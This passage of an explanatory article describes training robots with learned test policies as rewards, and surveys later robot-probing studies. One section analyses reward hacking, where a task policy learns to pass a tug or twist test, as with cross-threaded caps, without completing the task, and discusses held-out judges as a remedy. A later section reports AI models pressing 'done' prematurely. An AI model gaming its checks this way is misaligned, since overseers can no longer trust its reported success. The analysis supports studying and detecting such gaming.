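3. A second policy, the *test policy*, practises on a mixture of the person's locked doors and the robot's failures. Nobody tells it which kind it is facing. It earns reward for actions that make the two kinds look different.
4. The task policy trains again. After each attempt, the test policy acts on the result, and the classifier's score for the scene after the test becomes part of the task policy's reward.

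The classifier in step 4 is the same one that couldn't distinguish a locked door from one that was shut but unlocked, but after a tug it only has to distinguish a shut door from an open one.

### The two rewards

Let $P$ be the set of the person's successful examples, $N$ the set of failures and $s_0$ the object's state when the test begins. The test policy learns to maximise

$$\mathbb{E}_{s_0 \in P}\Big[\sum_t \log D(o_t)\Big] + \mathbb{E}_{s_0 \in N}\Big[\sum_t \log\big(1 - D(o_t)\big)\Big].$$

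The first term averages over successes and is highest when they still look like successes while the robot handles them. The second averages over failures and is highest when they look like failures. Both are summed over every moment $t$ of the test, so the robot scores higher if it exposes a failure early.

Suppose the classifier scores a shut door 0.9 and an open one 0.1. The robot then earns the following at each moment:

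| Action | Locked doors | Unlocked doors | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | stay shut | stay shut | log 0.9 + log 0.1 = −2.41 |
| Force every door open | open | open | log 0.1 + log 0.9 = −2.41 |
| Tug moderately | stay shut | open | log 0.9 + log 0.9 = −0.21 |

A test that is too weak and one that is too strong earn the same low reward.

The task policy's reward at moment $t$ of an attempt that ends at $T$ is

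$$\hat{R}(o_t) = \begin{cases} D(o_T) + \lambda D(o^*) & \text{if } t = T, \\ D(o_t) & \text{otherwise,} \end{cases}$$

where $o^*$ is the observation after the test. The terms $D(o_t)$ and $D(o_T)$ reward looking right, which guides the robot towards shutting the door in the first place. The term $\lambda D(o^*)$ rewards passing the test, and the number $\lambda$ sets its weight.

The robot can earn the reward for looking correct at every time step but the reward for passing the test only once, so the weight on the test reward, $\lambda$, has to be large. Over 100 time steps, looking correct can earn up to 100, while passing the test adds at most 10 if $\lambda = 10$. In the door experiment, the success rate was 32 percent with $\lambda = 10$, 54 percent with 100, 64 percent with 1,000, the value Huang and colleagues used, and 62 percent with 10,000.

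### Results

The learned tests are ones that a person might choose. The robot pulls on the door, pokes the bottom block of the tower, and gives the valve a light anticlockwise twist. Engineers still decided which actions were available. They added a fixed handle to the door so that pulling wouldn't turn the latch, and gave the stacking robot a different tool for poking. The test policy for the tower chose only the height, direction and strength of a built-in poke.

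| | Door | Stack | Valve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcomes the learned test classified correctly | 99.2% | 85.2% | 98% |
| Task success, rewarded by the learned test | 64.0% | 84.6% | 82% |
| The same, testing and retrying during the job | 95.8% | 88.4% | 99% |
| Task success, rewarded by a hand-written test | – | 61.3% | 85% |
| Task success, rewarded by the true state | 71.4% | 95.6% | 87% |

In all three tasks, using the learned test as the reward brought success rates within 5 to 11 percentage points of those achieved by rewarding the true state. Rewarding appearance alone gave 3.2, 31.0 and 2 percent.

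Learning the test mattered most for the tower, where the place and strength of the poke are critical. The hand-written test used the poke length that best separated good towers from bad ones, but its height and direction were random. For the valve, a fixed movement worked about as well as the learned one. Huang and colleagues had no hand-written test for the door because the simulated hand could move in too many ways.

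### Testing during the job

The test policy uses only information that the task policy also has, so the robot can keep running the test after training. The robot makes an attempt, leaves everything in place and runs the test. If the classifier's score is above 0.5, the robot stops. Otherwise the task policy continues from there, for up to ten rounds.

On the door, this did much better than training on the true state, because the true-state policy couldn't detect when to stop turning the latch, and extra time didn't help. When a check of the true state signaled when to stop, that policy reached 91 percent in three rounds and 98 percent in ten. The learned test's 95.8 percent is therefore close to the result with a perfect check.

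A policy that tracked the latch from memory could in principle do without the test, but an error in tracking would then go unnoticed.

Retrying helped much less with the tower. Suppose that every round is a fresh attempt with success probability $p$, and that the test is right with probability $a$ for good and bad results alike. The share of accepted results that are good is then

$$\frac{pa}{pa + (1-p)(1-a)}.$$

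This gives 99.5 percent for the door, 96.9 for the stack and 99.6 for the valve. The measured rates were 95.8, 88.4 and 99, so the stack falls furthest short of the calculated rate. Huang and colleagues attribute the remaining stacking failures to imprecise picking and placing, which can recur in every round. A poke can also knock over a good tower. The test may also be worse at detecting the trained policy's failures than the initial policy's failures, which it was trained on.

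### The cost in physical examples

The robot needed very different numbers of examples to learn to test a valve, a door and a stack, mainly because some tests destroy the example. A light twist couldn't undo a tightened valve, so the robot used the same one for all 100 practice tests of a successful outcome. For the door, 110 locked examples were enough for 250 tests. For the stack, the robot needed 10,000 tests and destroyed a good tower in about 7,000 of them.

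Even a good tower falls over easily, so the robot had to learn to poke hard enough to reveal the weights without toppling it. A simulator rebuilds a tower instantly, but a person who took 20 seconds per tower would need almost 39 hours to rebuild 7,000 of them. Huang and colleagues suggest penalising the test policy for destroying examples and encouraging reversible tests.

A gentle twist probably would not loosen a tight cap on a real bottle, but the cap's clamping force drops over time, as it did in Pisuchpen's measurements. A bottle could therefore stop being a valid success example during storage, and somebody would have to recheck it.

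The failures take less work to collect because the robot produces them itself, but some are mislabeled. The method counts every result of the initial policy as a failure, and in the stacking task about 31 percent were good towers. With 100 towers from the person and 100 from the robot, the method would label 31 of the 131 good towers as failures, and the test policy would earn reward for knocking those over. The policy can still learn, since most of the good towers are labeled correctly. Huang and colleagues recommend the method for tasks where the initial policy fails most of the time.

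If a picture already shows the outcome, the initial policy succeeds and a test adds little. For a door that only had to be closed, picture-based training succeeded in every attempt, and training with a learned test succeeded in 99 percent.

### From the valve to the bottle cap

The bottle cap was the paper's motivating example but wasn't part of its experiments. Two of the three tasks were simulated. The third used a real robot hand, which was trained on a single valve for about ten hours.

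The valve is the closest to a cap, but it is easier to test. Its motor either holds it or lets it turn freely, so a light twist shows which state it is in. With a cap, the twist has to be strong enough to open a loose one but too weak to open a tight one, and a different liner would change both limits. A test policy trained on one kind of bottle might therefore be wrong about another.

### Passing the test without doing the task

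A task policy rewarded for passing a test can learn to pass it without meeting the success condition. An unlatched door holds against a tug if it is wedged in its frame, and a cross-threaded cap may resist a gentle opening twist but still leak. The test result, like the camera image, is then the same for success and failure.

Suppose a robot starts with the mixture of caps in the first column below. It gets a reward of 1 when a cap resists the twist, and it trains with the same penalty for moving away from its initial policy as in the earlier examples ($\beta = 0.25$). The last column shows the result if the robot instead turns the bottle upside down in a random half of the tests, and only tight caps hold the water in.

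| Outcome | Before training | Twist only | Twist or upside down |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tight | 5% | 64.8% | 72.9% |
| Cross-threaded | 1% | 13.0% | 2.0% |
| Loose | 19% | 4.5% | 5.1% |
| Open | 75% | 17.8% | 20.0% |

The twist is much better than a photograph, but it makes cross-threaded caps 13 times as common. If cross-threading were also quicker than proper tightening, a robot trained without the penalty would end up cross-threading every cap.

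Varying the test helps here because a cross-threaded cap passes only half the time. Varying the strength of a gentle twist wouldn't help, since a jammed cap resists every gentle twist. Random variation can also weaken a test, as it did when the pokes at the tower were aimed randomly.

False successes, in which a robot passes the test but fails the task, were not common in the experiments of Huang and colleagues. With testing and retrying, 4.2 percent of the doors, 11.6 percent of the stacks and 1 percent of the valves ended as failures. Some of these had passed the test, but others may have run out of rounds, so the figures are upper limits on false successes.

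Another possible remedy is to retrain the test policy on the new policy's failures. In the published procedure, the test policy trains once, before the final round of task training. Repeating step 3 would let it look for actions that expose the new failures. An older project by Pinto and colleagues, which Huang and colleagues discuss, trained a grasping robot against an adversary that tugged at objects in the robot's grip. That project aimed to produce firmer grasps, whereas the test policy here supplies the reward.

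But the labels become less accurate as the robot improves. After training, about 85 percent of its towers are good, and counting them all as failures would reward the test policy for toppling good towers almost as often as for leaving them standing. Somebody would have to label the towers by a slower, more reliable method, such as weighing the blocks. Retraining also can't help if none of the available actions exposes the flaw.

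Engineers can detect the problem by keeping one test out of training. Wan, Yue and colleagues (2026), in *No Free Checker*, a survey of roughly 150 ways of judging robot behaviour, propose scoring a policy before and after training, both with the judge that trained it and with a panel of judges it never trained against. They then divide the panel's gain by the training judge's gain. For the caps trained on the twist alone, the share that passes the twist rises from 6 to 77.7 percent. The share that holds water upside down rises from 5 to 64.8 percent, so the ratio is

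$$\frac{64.8 - 5}{77.7 - 6} = 0.83,$$

and about a sixth of the apparent progress is false.

Wan and colleagues also recommend measuring a judge's errors on attempts from both the start and the end of training, because training pushes a policy towards those errors. The accuracies reported for the door, stack and valve come from the person's successes and the robot's failures, so they don't show how well the tests would catch failures by a policy trained against them. The survey describes as "largely undeveloped" the question of how far robot policies in general can train against a learned judge before the score becomes misleading. Most of the evidence comes from language models.

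### Later work on robots that probe

Little work seems to have followed directly from interactive reward functions. Several projects since 2024 let robots probe objects, but mainly to decide what to do next, and none of those described here trains one policy on the results of another policy's learned test. Wan and colleagues define a judge as something that takes in observations, a goal and a candidate behaviour and returns a score, which doesn't include acting on the object. The difficulty of collecting physical examples may be one reason so little work has followed.

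*AdaManip* (2025) deals with mechanisms whose state a camera can't see. Its simulator contains 277 objects in nine categories, including safes, microwaves and bottles. A safe may be locked, a window handle may turn in either direction, and a pressure cooker's lid lifts only at a certain angle. The robot learns by imitating demonstrations in which it first pulls on the safe's door and turns the knob only if the pull fails.

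Success rates ranged from 61 to 100 percent across the nine categories, compared with 36 to 87 percent for a similar imitation method without such demonstrations. For bottles, the rate was 87 percent when the demonstrations contained no failed tries, 94 percent with one and 44 percent with six, so repeating an uninformative test made learning harder. A real robot opened a bottle in 8 of 10 trials, a microwave in 7, and a safe and a pressure cooker in 5 each. *Adaptive Articulated Object Manipulation On The Fly with Foundation Model Reasoning* (2025) uses the same simulator for its main tests.

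In these tasks the robot opens things, so a camera can show whether it has succeeded. The pull reveals a hidden state at the start of the job, and the robot needs no test at the end. If the task were to close and lock the same safe, the robot would need the test at the end instead.

*Learning to Look* (2024) also uses two policies, one that seeks information and one that acts on it. The seeker learns by comparing how the acting policy behaves when given the seeker's findings with how it behaves when given the correct information. Training therefore requires the hidden fact, whereas Huang and colleagues' method requires only finished examples. In *PhysCaP* (2026), an AI agent that writes control programs estimates mass and stiffness from the robot's joint readings, for instance to find an empty can. It handles the most promising candidates first to avoid unnecessary probing.

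*Open-World Law-to-Action* (Mabrok, 2026) describes a simulated robot with explicit beliefs about what, if anything, is keeping a door or drawer shut. It may be free to open, jammed, released by a known part such as a knob, or released by something the robot hasn't noticed. A vision-language model suggests what could be holding it, and the robot pushes it and updates the probabilities based on what happens. In new kitchens, the robot completed 80 percent of its tasks this way, compared with 98 percent when it knew every part.

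Mabrok proves that touch alone can't distinguish a jammed part from one locked by something the robot hasn't noticed, because both stay still whatever the robot does with the parts it knows about. Looking again from another angle may reveal what the robot missed, and a second look raised the number of completed tasks from 284 to 329 out of 366. The same ambiguity affects a robot that tugs on a door to check its own work.

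Mabrok also shows that a robot can't separate friction from a constant load, such as a weight, if the part moves in only one direction. Friction changes sign when the motion reverses, but the load doesn't, so if the resisting forces in the two directions are $\tau_+$ and $\tau_-$, the load is $\tfrac{1}{2}(\tau_+ + \tau_-)$ and the friction is $\tfrac{1}{2}(\tau_+ - \tau_-)$. In principle, turning a cap slightly back and forth would reveal its clamping force in the same way. But the part of the torque that depends on the clamping force is only about a twentieth of the total, so small measurement errors would spoil the estimate.

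General-purpose AI models can also choose tests without any special training, though they often declare a task finished too early. *RoboQuest* (Liu, Majumder and colleagues, 2026) gave five models control of a simulated robot in ten tasks that require searching, inspecting or testing. The robot presses a button to signal that the task is finished. The best model, GPT-6 Astra, succeeded in 23.2 percent of episodes, and only 27 percent of its button presses were correct.

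For the three strongest models, 43 to 46 percent of failures happened because the robot never sought the evidence it needed, and 18 to 21 percent because a movement went wrong. Much of the missing evidence was behind doors and lids that the robot hadn't opened. But in a task where the robot had to weigh parcels to find an odd one, it put 71 to 84 percent of the wrongly chosen parcels in the box before any weighing could have shown whether they were odd.

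In a task close to the hidden lock, a chain of sliding bolts holds a lid shut. In some versions a cover hides which bolt blocks which, so the robot has to find the order by trying them. On chains of the same length, GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 94 percent of episodes without the cover and 96 percent with it, but needed about 40 percent more decisions when the cover was on. Claude Opus 5.5 dropped from 94 to 37 percent, and in about half of its failures it pulled the same blocked bolt three or more times.

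The models also damaged what they were examining. In one task, some mugs contained loose balls and had labels underneath, so tilting a mug to read the label could spill the balls. The scene included an empty bowl for the balls, but each model used it in at most 8 of 50 episodes. In the tasks with loose balls, only 4 of 38 attempts to recover a ball succeeded.

In the task closest to checking finished work, the robot steadies a wobbly stand by sliding a shim under its short leg, and can place a ball on top to see whether it rolls. Liu and colleagues wrote demonstrations in which the robot repeats the ball test after placing the shim. They trained a robot policy called π0.5 on 500 demonstrations of each task, but it never succeeded with the stand. That policy has no memory of earlier observations, so it couldn't compare the ball's movement before and after the repair. The five general-purpose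 models, which keep a record of the episode, succeeded in 2 to 24 percent of attempts. Part of the difficulty was mechanical, because even when the instruction named the short leg, the three models tested placed the shim correctly in only 35 to 60 percent of trials.
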